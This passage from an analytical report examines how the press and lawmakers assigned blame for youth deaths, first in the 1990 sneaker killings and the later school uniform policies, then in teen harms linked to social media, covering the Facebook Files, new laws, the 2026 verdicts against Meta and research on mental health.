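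*'You See a Red Rag, Shoot'* (1990), an interview that Sports Illustrated printed beside the article, added parents to the list of those blamed. Michael B. Green, a 22-year-old former member of the Crips, a Los Angeles gang, was serving 63 months for drug trafficking. He said that he and his friends used to beat up strangers for their Diadora or Ellesse shoes. He blamed boredom, poverty and broken families, and remembered looking into the stands during his football games and finding no parents there. He thought the violence would stop only if parents spent more time with their children while they were small.

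Green also described killings over clothes in which theft was not the motive. A boy could be killed for wearing the wrong shoes, cap or team jacket in the wrong neighbourhood. The Crips wore British Knights shoes because they took the brand's initials to mean "Blood Killer", after their rivals, the Bloods. The makers of British Knights did not choose that meaning, and a lower price or a more modest commercial would not have removed it.

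The article and the interview count as "mixed" because together they blamed the users, the product and society. A legislator who wanted to act on them could have started with policing, poverty, advertising or parents.

### The replies

Danzig's magazine, Advertising Age, had published an editorial on violence over advertised shoes and jackets in early April, a month before Telander's "Senseless". Danzig wrote to Sports Illustrated that the problem was one for "every company, every ad agency and every marketing executive", not just the shoe industry. He accepted some responsibility on behalf of advertisers in general, but he also made Nike only one company among thousands.

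Faltinek, speaking for the sporting goods trade, accepted no blame and faulted society instead. He predicted that status symbols would change but the deaths would continue. He had a point, since people had robbed each other for clothes long before Nike existed, but this doesn't settle whether advertising made the problem worse.

Joseph Brown, the reader who told Sports Illustrated to stop asking athletes to be role models, rejected both Faltinek's and Telander's explanations. He had grown up poor and Black on Chicago's South Side in the 1960s, and he and his friends had worked and saved for the Converse All Stars they wanted. "We never thought of killing to dress," he wrote. He thought two decades of theories that blamed society had encouraged self-pity and helped to cause the killings.

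The Los Angeles Times commentary said that sports writers in almost every press room had spent two months arguing about whether Jordan should insist on endorsing a much cheaper shoe, go on television to tell drug dealers not to buy his, or give up the endorsement. The commentator would have admired Jordan for doing any of these things but thought it racist to demand them of him when nobody had demanded as much of white athletes such as the tennis player John McEnroe. The commentary also mentioned a Chicago shoe shop whose most popular model cost $39 and had been around for 20 years, which doesn't fit the view that high prices and new advertising explain the demand.

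The film director Spike Lee, a more direct target than most, had appeared with Jordan in Nike's commercials as Mars Blackmon, a fan who insists that "it's gotta be the shoes". The New York Post attacked Lee, Jordan and Nike's advertising together. According to Complex, Lee answered that people should deal with "the conditions that make a kid put so much importance" on sneakers, a jacket or gold. Telander asked in reply why Lee didn't deal with those conditions himself, "instead of hanging onto Michael's ankles". Lee may well have been right about the conditions, but Nike was paying him to make children want the shoes.

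Much of the public took less interest in the companies than Telander had. Complex argued that the mainstream audience focused on urban decay and ignored what Grigo had said about the sales representatives. Grigo's experience supports this. He appeared on Larry King's talk show as a man standing up to drug dealers, and received a call from the White House. He suspected that officials were interested because he was "taking on African-American drug dealers". He had been asking why clever young businessmen had nothing better to do than sell drugs.

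If Grigo was right about the call, officials picked the part of a mixed story that suited their government's existing war on drugs. They found a shopkeeper to admire in the article, but it was not the source of their drug policy.

### What happened to James David Martin

The killing of Michael Thomas turned out to be a poor example of a murder over shoes. Martin pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter and served seven years. It emerged that he had also sexually assaulted Thomas, and that the shoes he took did not fit. Complex reported that Martin's mother beat his sister to death when he was six.

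After his release, Martin strangled and stabbed a relative, who survived. In 2005 he killed his wife. Investigators later matched his DNA to traces on the fingernails of Marleny Cruz, a 14-year-old girl whose body was found in a Bronx street in 1998, and in October 2016 he pleaded guilty to manslaughter over her death. A judge added 20 years to his sentence. A Bronx detective told DNAinfo (2016) that Martin met the criteria for a serial killer.

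DNAinfo's report of the sentencing did not mention shoes. It gave one sentence to a 15-year-old boy, presumably Thomas, whose murder prosecutors had also linked to Martin. Thomas's death, which had been the opening example in a national story about sneakers in 1990, was a detail in this 2016 local story about a man who strangled people.

Martin did steal the shoes, and wanting them may have been one of his motives. Telander could not have known in May 1990 whom Martin would go on to kill. We also can't infer anything from Martin's case about Demetrick Walker, who shot Johnny Bates in what looks like a straightforward robbery. But Martin's case does weaken the shoes as an explanation for the death that readers learned about first. Reporters who call a death a "sneaker killing" because the victim's Air Jordans are missing are guessing the killer's motive from what he took.

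The same difficulty applies to any count of such deaths.

### Where the figure of 1,200 deaths came from

In November 2015 several websites reported that about 1,200 Americans a year were dying over sneakers. The number appeared in the documentary *Sneakerheadz*, part of which GQ had put online. Complex (2015) called this a "new investigation" and converted the figure to more than twenty deaths a week. MTV used the number in its headline, *An Estimated 1,200 Americans Die Every Year Because Of Sneakers*.

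There had been no investigation, at least not of the number. The film's director, David Friendly, told Quartz's *Fatal muggings for shoes are partially due to sneaker hype* that the figure came from ABC News, which had reported an estimate by opponents of the way companies market sneakers. Quartz then added a note that nobody had corroborated the estimate and that it might well be too high. The steps were therefore:

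1. Campaigners against sneaker marketing made an estimate.
2. ABC News reported it as theirs.
3. The documentary repeated it as an estimate, without the campaigners.
4. Websites repeated it from the documentary.
5. After a 17-year-old died in Washington in December 2017, NewsOne stated as plain fact that approximately 1,200 people a year die in this way.

HelloBeautiful, citing the same director, gave the number as at least 1,000. The two articles' figures differ by 200 deaths, so the estimate probably did not come from a careful count.

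Official statistics can be used to check the figure of 1,200. *Murder Victims*, a federal table of FBI figures, lists 1,077 murders in the course of robbery in 2000, 993 in 2004, 930 in 2005 and 1,041 in 2006. All four totals are below 1,200, even though they include every robbery murder that police identified in the United States, including those of shopkeepers, taxi drivers and people carrying cash.

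Robbery murders were more common when Telander was writing. Another edition of *Murder Victims* puts them at 9.2 percent of 20,273 murders in 1990, or about 1,865. Even then, 1,200 sneaker deaths would have made up nearly two-thirds of all robbery murders.

Police may have recorded some of these killings as arguments over property or money. Adding every murder in that category raises the 2005 total to about 1,130, still short of the claim. The totals for 2000 and 2004 rise to slightly above 1,200, but the claim would hold for those years only if almost every fatal robbery and fatal quarrel about money in the country had been over sneakers.

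The check is imperfect because the tables stop nine years before the documentary and rely on police conclusions rather than court findings. About 44 percent of the murders in 1990 fell under neither felonies nor arguments, and some killings over clothing could be among them, especially if gangs were involved. The figure is still almost certainly much too high, because it would take a very large number of hidden cases to make it correct, and no source has offered evidence of them.

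Quartz noted that no agency keeps an official tally, so nobody has a better number. Individual killings are well documented, and robberies without a death were evidently much more common. "Senseless" described 50 or 60 thefts of sportswear a month in one area of Chicago. Udi Avshalom, who owned a chain of shoe shops, told Complex that boys would wait on New York corners in the 1980s and knock out a customer who left a shop with the right pair. He added that robbers would not kill anyone if they could get the shoes without doing so.

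Without a count, it is hard to say whether the reaction of 1990 was a moral panic. Friendly argued that even one death would justify manufacturers taking every possible precaution. That may be a good argument for precautions, but it makes the unsupported claim about 1,200 unnecessary.

### Race in the coverage

Telander's suspects included an "underclass", a word many readers would have understood to mean Black people in cities. Kevin McNutt, a writer and basketball referee from the Washington area, recalled in 2010 that the media had presented sneaker crime as "supposedly and exclusively a black youth phenomenon". A former classmate who had been a police officer for 30 years told him that such crimes had risen, but no more than crimes over team jackets and other sportswear. Complex, which quoted McNutt, wrote that Black and white children both stole clothes. It argued that the shoes made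 headlines because middle-aged white readers found them baffling.

Bush makes a more theoretical version of this argument in *The Racial Life of Things*, a dissertation on how sneakers acquired a racial meaning. Bush dates the change to Jordan's partnership with Nike in 1984 and the National Basketball Association's ban on his first signature shoe, and argues that Americans then came to associate Black men with sneakers more closely than with perhaps any other consumer product. C. L. Cole, a scholar of sport, had made a related argument in the 1990s about Nike, Jordan and the American fear of urban crime. If they are right, Sports Illustrated did not need to mention race on its cover, because a pair of Air Jordans and the threat of murder were enough to suggest it.

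Reactions to Grigo's sign are the most concrete evidence that audiences understood the story this way. He told Complex that many Black people thought he was singling out young Black men, and that many white men thought so too and liked him for it.

In a letter to Sports Illustrated, a student named Eric Katz described a sneaker robbery in the Soviet Union. A classmate of his on an exchange visit had given his host, Andrei, a pair of $80 Nikes. A group of Russian boys, one of them carrying mace, stopped Andrei in the street and took the shoes. The robber gave Andrei his own pair in return, which was apparently the local custom. Katz wrote that a problem Americans might think was theirs alone had turned out to be worldwide. The moral condition of American cities doesn't easily explain this robbery. It suggests that Nike's shoes could attract robbers wherever people wanted them and couldn't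 easily get them.

But most of the evidence about race is interpretation or memory. Bush studied advertisements, news images and consumers' stories, which can help explain how an association works but not how many newspaper articles relied on it. Netherland and Hansen supported their claims about drug coverage with a sample of articles, whereas the claims about sneaker coverage rest on a few people's impressions and a close reading of one famous cover. The victims were also disproportionately young Black men, according to Quartz, so a reporter who treated every victim as equally newsworthy would still have written mostly about Black neighbourhoods. The fairer complaint is about how writers explained the killings. Brown and Telander, who disagreed about nearly everything else, both wrote of moral failure in the inner city, though nobody wrote of moral failure among Andrei's neighbours.

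### What people asked of the shoe companies

In August 1990, three months after the cover story, Operation PUSH, a Chicago civil rights organisation founded by Jesse Jackson, called on Black Americans to boycott Nike over jobs and investment. PUSH objected that Nike sold a great many shoes to Black customers while employing few Black people in senior positions and giving little business to Black-owned firms. Nike could have met these demands without changing the price of its shoes or the content of its commercials, so the boycott is poor evidence that coverage of the killings turned organised campaigners against the company.

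Demands that did concern violence became more specific two decades later. Unheard Voices Magazine (2011) reported that crowds fought over a limited release of $200 Air Jordans in December 2011, and that ministers and community leaders called on Nike and Jordan to change how they sold the shoes. Critics in 1990 had mostly complained about high prices and seductive advertising, but now they complained about scarcity, since Nike could make as many pairs as it liked and chose to make few.

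A year later, Joshua Woods, a 22-year-old Texan, bought a pair of Air Jordans at a mall, and someone followed him home and shot him dead. His mother, Dazie Williams, founded an organisation called Life Over Fashion. According to Dunne, who covered the murder trial, she asked companies to produce more pairs of their most coveted shoes. HelloBeautiful quoted her as saying that "Nike and Michael Jordan didn't pull the trigger," but she thought their power gave them a responsibility to act. This is an almost pure example of treatment responsibility, and she was asking very little of Nike, which would have sold more shoes by agreeing.

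Jordan telephoned her with his condolences, and she told the makers of *Sneakerheadz* that she was in constant contact with a Nike vice-president. MTV reported that Nike moved its releases from midnight to the morning, hoping people would be less aggressive, and that Adidas introduced an app for selling sought-after shoes. Both measures deal with crowds outside shops, so they would not have helped Woods, whose killer waited until he had left.

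Jordan Brand, the part of Nike that sells the shoes, made its first statement on the violence in 2016, a generation after Telander's interview with Jordan. Hypebeast's *Jordan Brand Releases Statement on Sneaker Violence for the First Time* quotes an executive who called such robberies "systemically bad" and then spoke about how many people sneakers had inspired.

A family that wanted to hold a shoe company legally responsible would have had a harder case than the families now suing social media companies. A court would have found no fault in the shoe itself, and would have had to decide whether a robbery was a foreseeable result of a commercial and why the company should answer for a crime that somebody else freely chose to commit. Telander's clippings might have helped show that the robberies were foreseeable, since they gave companies some warning, but they would have done little to show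 why a company should be liable for another person's crime.

Legislators would also have had difficulty limiting the power of Nike's marketing. Complex suggested that this would require rules on fashion advertising as strict as those on tobacco, and called the idea far-fetched. Tobacco injures the people who buy it, but basketball shoes are a legal and harmless product, and advertising them is lawful speech. Congress would also have had to explain why it was restricting Air Jordans but not gold chains and leather jackets.

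### Uniforms

Students were a much easier target for school officials, who could tell them what to wear. In 1987 Cherry Hill Elementary, which served a mostly Black neighbourhood in Baltimore, became one of the first American public schools to introduce uniforms. Parents supported the plan as a way to save money on clothes and spare children the pressure to compete over them. Some also feared violence, since a student in the city had been wounded the year before in a fight over sunglasses. Telander's Sports Illustrated article came three years later, so it cannot have inspired the policy, although the magazine's cover may have made uniforms easier to win support for elsewhere.

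Gangs gave schools another reason to control clothing. The Los Angeles Times' *No Sporting Chance* (1991) reported that teachers and administrators in Southern California were forbidding students to wear certain caps and jackets. Police warned that gang members could mistake an ordinary fan for a rival. The authorities attributed 650 of the county's killings in 1990 to street gangs, up from 554 the year before, though most of those killings presumably had nothing to do with clothing.

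These bans fit Green's account of clothes as gang symbols better than Telander's account of advertising. If a team jacket marks a boy as an enemy, taking it off may protect him on the way to class. If a commercial has persuaded him that he is worthless without a pair of Air Jordans, a school rule doesn't change the advertising or stop the shoes from being sold. A uniform can partly address both problems, which probably helped people support it without agreeing on why children were being robbed.

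In 1994 Long Beach, a California city with a serious gang problem, became the first large urban school district to require uniforms in all its elementary and middle schools. A state law of the same year allowed districts to require uniforms as long as parents could opt out. The law, which concerned clothing and violence, affected students and their parents.

President Clinton then adopted the idea, saying in his January 1996 State of the Union address that public schools should be able to require uniforms if this meant that teenagers would "stop killing each other over designer jackets". The Department of Education followed with a *Manual on School Uniforms* for school districts, which listed less violence and theft over "designer clothing or expensive sneakers" among the possible benefits.

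The federal government had accepted that clothes could get children killed. Its manual gave schools advice that was not legally binding. The government didn't use the speech or the manual to ask manufacturers to lower their prices, change their advertising or make more shoes. Someone who believes that victims' social standing decides who gets regulated could fairly point out that the children at risk were disproportionately poor and Black, and that officials chose to regulate them instead of a rich company.

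A less sinister explanation, which is compatible with the first, is that a school board has authority over its students and none over Nike. Uniforms cost the government almost nothing, no industry had much reason to lobby against them, and a president could recommend them without a vote in Congress. Baltimore had also given others a policy to copy, as Kingdon would have expected. Because parents at Cherry Hill supported the policy, it is hard to see it simply as something white officials imposed on Black children.

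### Whether uniforms reduced violence

Long Beach seemed to offer strong evidence for the policy. In the first year, the district reported 36 percent less school crime overall, with half as many weapons offences and about half as many fights. Clinton's manual repeated these figures, which did much to persuade other districts.

The Long Beach results are weaker evidence for uniforms than they look. Every elementary and middle school in the district adopted uniforms at the same time, so there were no similar schools without them for comparison. Staff who had just introduced a strict new policy were probably also watching students more closely. Crime was also falling in most of the country. According to Complex, the national violent crime rate fell by about half between 1990 and 2015, a drop few people would attribute to school uniforms.

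The sociologists David Brunsma and Kerry Ann Rockquemore made a broader comparison in 1998, using a national survey of tenth-grade students. After allowing for other differences between students and schools, they found that uniforms had no direct effect on behaviour problems, drug use or attendance. Students in uniform did slightly worse academically. But most of the uniformed students went to Catholic schools, so the study is weaker evidence of what happens when a public school in a violent neighbourhood changes its rules.

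In 2012 the economists Elisabetta Gentile and Scott Imberman came closer to answering this question with a study of a large urban school district in the American Southwest. Each school there decided whether and when to adopt uniforms, so they could follow the same schools and students before and after the change. Attendance improved in the secondary grades, and elementary schools kept more of their teachers. These results are useful to schools, but they don't show that uniforms stop teenagers from killing each other, as Clinton had hoped.

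That hope would be hard to test in a single school district, because murders over clothing are so rare that a real drop would be hard to tell from chance. Many of these murders also happen where no uniform rule applies. Michael Thomas died in the woods, and Joshua Woods was 22 and on his way home from a shopping mall.

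## Social media: how blame moved from bullies and parents to design

Megan Meier died in October 2006, but few people outside her Missouri suburb heard about it until a local newspaper ran a column about her in November 2007. National reporters took up the story within days. The 16-year-old boy who had befriended Megan on MySpace and then turned on her did not exist. Police suspected a neighbour, Lori Drew, of inventing him with an 18-year-old employee and Drew's daughter, who had once been Megan's friend. Drew was easy to blame because she was an adult who had apparently tricked a child, and the coverage said little about MySpace.

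### Laws against bullies

Missouri responded quickly to the news reports. Governor Matt Blunt set up a task force, and in May 2008 legislators approved a bill that included many of its proposals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missouri passes cyber-bullying bill*. Police had filed no charges, partly because the state's harassment law covered only writing and telephone calls. Blunt said that social networking sites had "opened a new door for criminals and bullies". He presented the sites as something that bad people used, and the bill did not regulate the companies that ran them.

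The law followed the facts of the case closely. According to the Missouri Senate's *General Column* (2008), it made harassment a felony, with up to four years in prison, if the offender was at least 21 and the victim 17 or younger. Drew was 49 and Megan was 13.

Federal prosecutors charged Drew in Los Angeles, where MySpace was based, under an anti-hacking law. They argued that by using a false profile she had broken MySpace's terms of service and so accessed its computers without authorisation. On this theory, the company was closer to a victim than to a suspect. A jury convicted her of three misdemeanours in November 2008. The judge acquitted her in August 2009 because the same reasoning would have made criminals of the many people who ignore a website's terms.

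On the day Missouri's legislators passed their bill, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected MySpace from a lawsuit over the sexual assault of a girl who had a profile on the site. Megan's parents never sued anybody, and they would probably have lost a suit against MySpace, so the law gave reporters little reason to treat the company as a culprit.

Several other states took up similar bills after Megan's death, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Mo. governor signs law against cyber-bullying* (2008). More than twenty states eventually passed laws on electronic bullying. Some of these laws punished harassers, and others required schools to adopt policies. A federal bill named after Megan failed in Congress.

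American news reports of the period blamed much the same people as the laws did. *Cyberbullying in US Mainstream Media* (Milosevic, 2012) examined six years of coverage and found that television concentrated on dramatic incidents and mainly blamed the individuals involved, with little discussion of other causes or remedies. *Talking about School Bullying* (Kim and Telleen) found that news reports on school bullying in general named victims and their families as a cause more often than anyone else. Reporters looked to schools and teachers for a solution, and least often to the bullies and their families.

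*Cautionary Tales*, by Young, Chen and colleagues, found that newspaper stories about cyberbullying relied heavily on cases of young people who had died by suicide. In a sample of 184 American newspaper articles about such deaths, most suggested that the suicide had a single cause. Sometimes that explanation came from an official. In 2013 a Florida sheriff publicly attributed a girl's suicide to bullying by two other girls, and reporters repeated the claim. Dan Romer, who studied adolescents and communication at the University of Pennsylvania, told Poynter (2013), a journalism institute, that the sheriff had "no training to make this judgment".

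### Molly Russell and harmful content

The story of Molly Russell, who died in November 2017, involved no bully. Most people first heard of her in January 2019, when her father, Ian Russell, told the BBC that Instagram had "helped kill my daughter". Her family had found many posts about depression, self-harm and suicide on her accounts, some of which the platforms' software had recommended to her. Within three weeks of the interview, the British health secretary had written to technology companies and Instagram had promised to remove graphic images of self-harm.

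Megan's death led to a law against harassers, while Molly's led to demands on companies. The available suspects explain this difference better than the girls' social standing does, since both were white, they were about the same age, and both had parents willing to talk to reporters. In Molly's case, the possible culprits were a family who had noticed little wrong and platforms that had sent a depressed 14-year-old more posts about depression.

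The 2022 inquest gave the second choice official support. According to evidence presented there, Molly had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, and about 2,100 of them concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The coroner concluded that such material contributed to her death, but did not rule that Meta had acted unlawfully, because English law doesn't allow a coroner to decide who is liable.

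The case came to dominate British reporting on social media and suicide. *The representation of adolescent social media use* (Davies, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2025) examined 307 articles that British newspapers and the BBC published between 2014 and June 2024. Of the 73 that discussed suicide, 49 mentioned one teenager whose death a coroner had linked to social media. Davies and colleagues withheld the name, but the description fits Molly Russell.

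Social media's effect on mental health came up as a risk in 157 articles, some of which gave more than one explanation for the harm.

| How social media harms mental health | Articles |
|---|---|
| Harmful content, such as posts promoting self-harm | 56 (36%) |
| No explanation | 40 (25%) |
| Too much time online | 25 (16%) |
| Online conflict, including cyberbullying | 16 (10%) |
| Comparison with other people | 14 (9%) |
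| Addiction | 5 (3%) |

By this measure, British reporters worried much more about what teenagers saw than about who bullied them. They seldom blamed addiction, although it is the main complaint in the American lawsuits. Unlike the American lawyers, they did not have to get round Section 230, which generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

The Online Safety Act 2023 is also largely about content. Platforms must keep children from seeing posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and must assess the risks their recommendation software creates. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Parliament also kept some of the blame on users by making it a crime to encourage someone to seriously harm themselves.

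The coverage of Molly Russell's death cannot have started the policy behind the Act, although the Act fits that coverage well. Ministers had promised a law on social media in May 2018, eight months before the BBC interview with her father, Ian Russell, and they introduced the bill six months before the inquest reached its conclusion. The coverage may have sustained the policy, since the bill took 19 months to pass, under three prime ministers, and Ian Russell campaigned for it throughout.

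### The Facebook Files

Molly's father could show what she had seen, but not what the company knew about the effects of that material. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before she left Facebook. The company renamed itself Meta a few weeks later. In the best-known document, a 2019 slide, the company's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

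This was weak evidence about mental health, because the researchers had asked teenagers what they thought Instagram did to them, which people are not very good at judging. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image problems. It added that body image was the only one of 12 issues on which struggling girls were more likely to say Instagram made things worse than better.

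The slide was much stronger evidence about the company. Whether or not the researchers were right, they had told their employer that its product was hurting children. In October 2021 Haugen told a Senate subcommittee that the company's leaders knew how to make Facebook and Instagram safer but had "put their astronomical profits before people". In Stone's terms, the story had moved from carelessness towards intent. Haugen also asked senators to look at how the software ranked posts rather than at the posts themselves, and a company can't easily blame its users for the ranking.

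A bipartisan group of state attorneys general then opened an investigation following newspaper reports, first in The Wall Street Journal, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). In 2023, the investigation led to a lawsuit by 29 states, which accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding the harm.

### Few studies count the blame

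Hardly anyone has counted what share of articles blamed users, parents, society or platforms before and after 2021. Davies and colleagues recorded risks and benefits but not who was blamed. *Examining Mainstream News Media Narratives on Youth Online Safety* (2024), a review of 157 articles, found that the articles favoured restricting young people's use, but that finding doesn't show whom they blamed.

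The closest thing to a count of blame is a study of 360 online articles from ten British and Irish news outlets, published within 90 days either side of March 2025, when Netflix released *Adolescence*, a drama about a boy who murders a girl from his class. Coders recorded whether each article assigned responsibility for keeping young people safe online to the government, parents, schools, technology companies or young people themselves. That is treatment responsibility rather than blame, as this report uses the terms.

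After the release of *Adolescence*, the number of articles almost doubled, and more of them were alarmist or called for measures such as complete phone bans. But they were less likely than before to hold technology companies responsible for protecting children. The change was fairly small (an association of 0.14, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect), but it counts against the idea that blame has moved steadily towards the product. The series gave reporters other things to write about, including misogyny. Irish outlets put more responsibility on parents and schools than British ones did.

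People who advise journalists and campaigners evidently think parents still get too much of the blame. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Beyond ‘too much screen time’* warns reporters against holding families entirely responsible and suggests looking into how companies test features that keep users engaged. The FrameWorks Institute's *Moving from Crisis Toward Opportunity* (2026), a guide for advocates, recommends speaking to parents without blaming or shaming them.

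### Laws on design and laws on age

Two senators from the subcommittee that heard Haugen testify introduced the Kids Online Safety Act four months later. The bill would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design features do not contribute to harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. Bereaved parents lobbied for it, and the Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024. Critics on the left and right feared that it would lead platforms to suppress lawful speech, and technology companies lobbied against it. Despite sympathetic coverage, damaging documents and an organised campaign, the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

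States moved faster, and Australia went further than most of them. All of their laws put duties on companies, but they affect young people in different ways.

| Law | What companies must do | What changes for young users |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2022 | Assess how their designs could harm children and set strong privacy defaults | They keep their accounts, with safer settings |
| Utah, 2023 (replaced in 2024) | Get a parent's consent for a minor's account and block access overnight | They need permission and have a curfew |
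| New York, 2024 | Stop using personalised feeds and overnight notifications for minors unless a parent consents | They keep their accounts, with a plainer feed |
| Florida, 2024 | Close the accounts of children under 14 and get a parent's consent at 14 and 15 | The youngest lose their accounts |
| Australia, 2024 | Take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts | They lose their accounts |

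Industry groups challenged many of the state laws as restrictions on free speech, and a judge blocked California's in 2023 before it took effect.

Florida's law shows how blaming a product can lead to limits on its users. The law applies to platforms with features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, so legislators evidently thought the design was the problem. But it requires those platforms to remove children rather than the features.

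Australia's law also changes what children can do and leaves the product on sale, as school uniform rules did when officials were worried about a different product. Companies can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, and children and parents face no penalty. But a 15-year-old who uses a platform to talk to friends loses the account, and a 16-year-old gets the same feed as before. An age limit may still be sensible, especially if nobody knows how to make the feed safe.

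Australia offers some of the best evidence of the press's influence on regulation, because a newspaper campaign there got what it asked for unusually quickly and exactly. In May 2024 News Corp's Australian newspapers launched "Let Them Be Kids", a campaign that included interviews with bereaved parents and a petition to raise the minimum age for social media to 16. The government announced in September that it would legislate, and Parliament passed the law at the end of November. The law took effect in December 2025.

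But the newspapers were one influence among several. The premier of South Australia had begun work on a state ban after his wife read a book by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. A radio presenter ran a separate campaign for the same age limit. News Corp also had a commercial dispute with Meta, which had said in March 2024 that it would stop paying Australian publishers for news. Its campaign may have been sincere, but News Corp was acting as an interest group as well as a news organisation.

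### The 2026 verdicts

The Los Angeles trial in which Mark Zuckerberg appeared concerned an injury, not a death. A 20-year-old woman, whom the court identified as KGM or Kaley, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that the addiction worsened her mental health problems. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants. Her lawyers concentrated on endless feeds and autoplaying videos, and the defendants repeatedly objected that the evidence was straying into content, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

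In March 2026, after five weeks, the jury found that both companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, or even the main one, so the verdict does not rule out that she had other problems.

Both companies filed notices of appeal in July after failing to get a new trial. YouTube had argued at trial that it is not a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The appeal judges could still overturn the verdict under Section 230 if they decide that the case was really about content.

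The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety, and imposed a $375 million penalty. The state's attorney general had brought the case, so the jury did not have to decide what had made one particular person ill. In August the judge decided that Meta must take measures to protect its youngest users and pay another $567 million for young people's mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. That brought the total to $942 million. Investors seemed unconcerned, the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reported. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025.

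The New Mexico ruling relied on public nuisance, an old legal idea that lets a state act against conduct that harms the whole community, such as polluting a river. In *Lessons from New Mexico*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) objected that states were using public nuisance to make judges redesign services that consist of speech. This worry is reasonable, because a legislature has to debate a change to a feed before ordering it, and voters can remove the legislators. But Congress had passed nothing, and the attorneys general were able to sue.

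The much larger case brought by the other states ended on 26 August, a week after the trial began. Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion. *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026) gives the amount as "up to $17.1 billion". The settlement equals about a month of Meta's revenue and a little over 1 percent of what Meta had said the states were demanding. It covers the states' claims but not those of the families who are suing.

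Meta also agreed to change its platforms. According to Ortutay, it will put a "hard cap" on the daily time that children can spend on Instagram and Facebook, stop notifications during school hours and limit the display of "like" counts. It will also check ages more thoroughly, improve parental controls and filter out harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm. The states had accused Meta of addictive design, but only some of these measures change the design itself. Others restrict children's use, rely on parents or filter content, an issue the lawsuits had tried to avoid.

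In 2008 the governor of Missouri blamed criminals and bullies when he announced protection for children. Jay Jones, the elected attorney general of Virginia, blamed Meta when he made a similar announcement, saying the company "intentionally deceived the public about the addictive and harmful design features". His statement remains an allegation because the settlement ended the trial before a jury could decide whether it was true.

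### Does social media cause mental illness?

The scientific dispute is mostly about the average teenager. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argued that depression and self-harm rose sharply among teenagers, especially girls, in the early 2010s because smartphones and social media had replaced play, sleep and time with friends. He recommended no social media before 16. The psychologist Candice Odgers wrote in her review for *Nature* that the book's central claim was "not supported by science". She thought it more likely that unhappy teenagers use social media differently or more often, and that other causes had been neglected.

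The critics often cite a 2019 figure from Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. Eating potatoes had a similar association. Haidt replied that they had combined social media with television and other uses, and boys with girls. For girls and social media alone, he and his colleagues put the correlation at about 0.15 to 0.20, which would account for 2 to 4 percent of the variation. That is several times larger but still modest, and neither figure establishes causation.

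Experiments are better at testing cause and effect, though most have involved adults. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks and reported in 2020 that their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. A larger experiment, published in 2025, found smaller improvements in people's emotional state after six weeks without Facebook (0.06 standard deviations) or Instagram (0.04). Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations.

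Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and also got an average effect of about 0.09, but he could not rule out zero and concluded that the experiments did not support claims of harm. The two sides therefore disagree less about the numbers than about what they mean. Haidt argues that such experiments miss most of the damage, because a girl who gives up Instagram on her own is left out while all her friends stay on it. If he is right, only a change that affects whole groups would show the full effect. His argument is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to refute with existing experiments.

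Newer studies that followed the same children over time have not settled the matter. In 2025 Jason Nagata and colleagues reported on nearly 12,000 American children who were nine or ten at the start. When a child's use of social media rose, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. This supports Haidt's view over the idea that unhappiness comes first, though the association was small. A study of about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester, published a few months later, found no sign that more time on social media led to more anxiety or depression.

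None of this shows whether social media contributed to a particular death. A product could badly harm a few teenagers and barely affect the rest, and its average effect would still be close to zero. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality Among Youth* uses 29,124 summaries of investigations into the deaths of Americans aged 10 to 24, and identifies 12 kinds of online activity that investigators or relatives had considered relevant to a suicide. Relatives may be wrong about the cause, as reporters were about Michael Thomas's shoes, but the variety of activities suggests that "time on social media" is too crude a measure of what might hurt somebody.

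### How news reports convey the dispute

Most of the British press articles that Davies and colleagues studied did not acknowledge the debate among researchers about whether social media causes harm. In their sample, 98 percent of articles mentioned a risk of social media and 16 percent mentioned a benefit. Only 31 percent cited any research, most often from charities or government bodies, and only 22 of the 122 references to research mentioned its limitations. In one survey, 65 percent of British adults chose social media as a main reason for the rise in teenagers' mental health problems, a far more confident view than the studies support.

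The choice of sources probably contributes to this. Government officials, charities and relatives were more likely to talk about risks, while researchers, young people and the companies were more likely to talk about benefits. Reporters quoted relatives in 50 articles and researchers in 22. Relatives were sometimes more cautious than the newspaper. One headline blamed social media for the killing of a teenager after an argument there, although the teenager's father suggested in the article that social media was not to blame.

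Court reporting has a different weakness, which is that doubts about the science can come only from the defendant. The ABC News articles on the Los Angeles verdict made clear what the jury had found and what the companies disputed. But in the first article, the only doubt about the science came from a Meta spokesperson, who said that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Readers have good reason to discount that claim when they hear it only from a defendant, though Odgers or Orben might have said something similar with nothing to gain from it.

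## Chatbot suicides: what the news reports say

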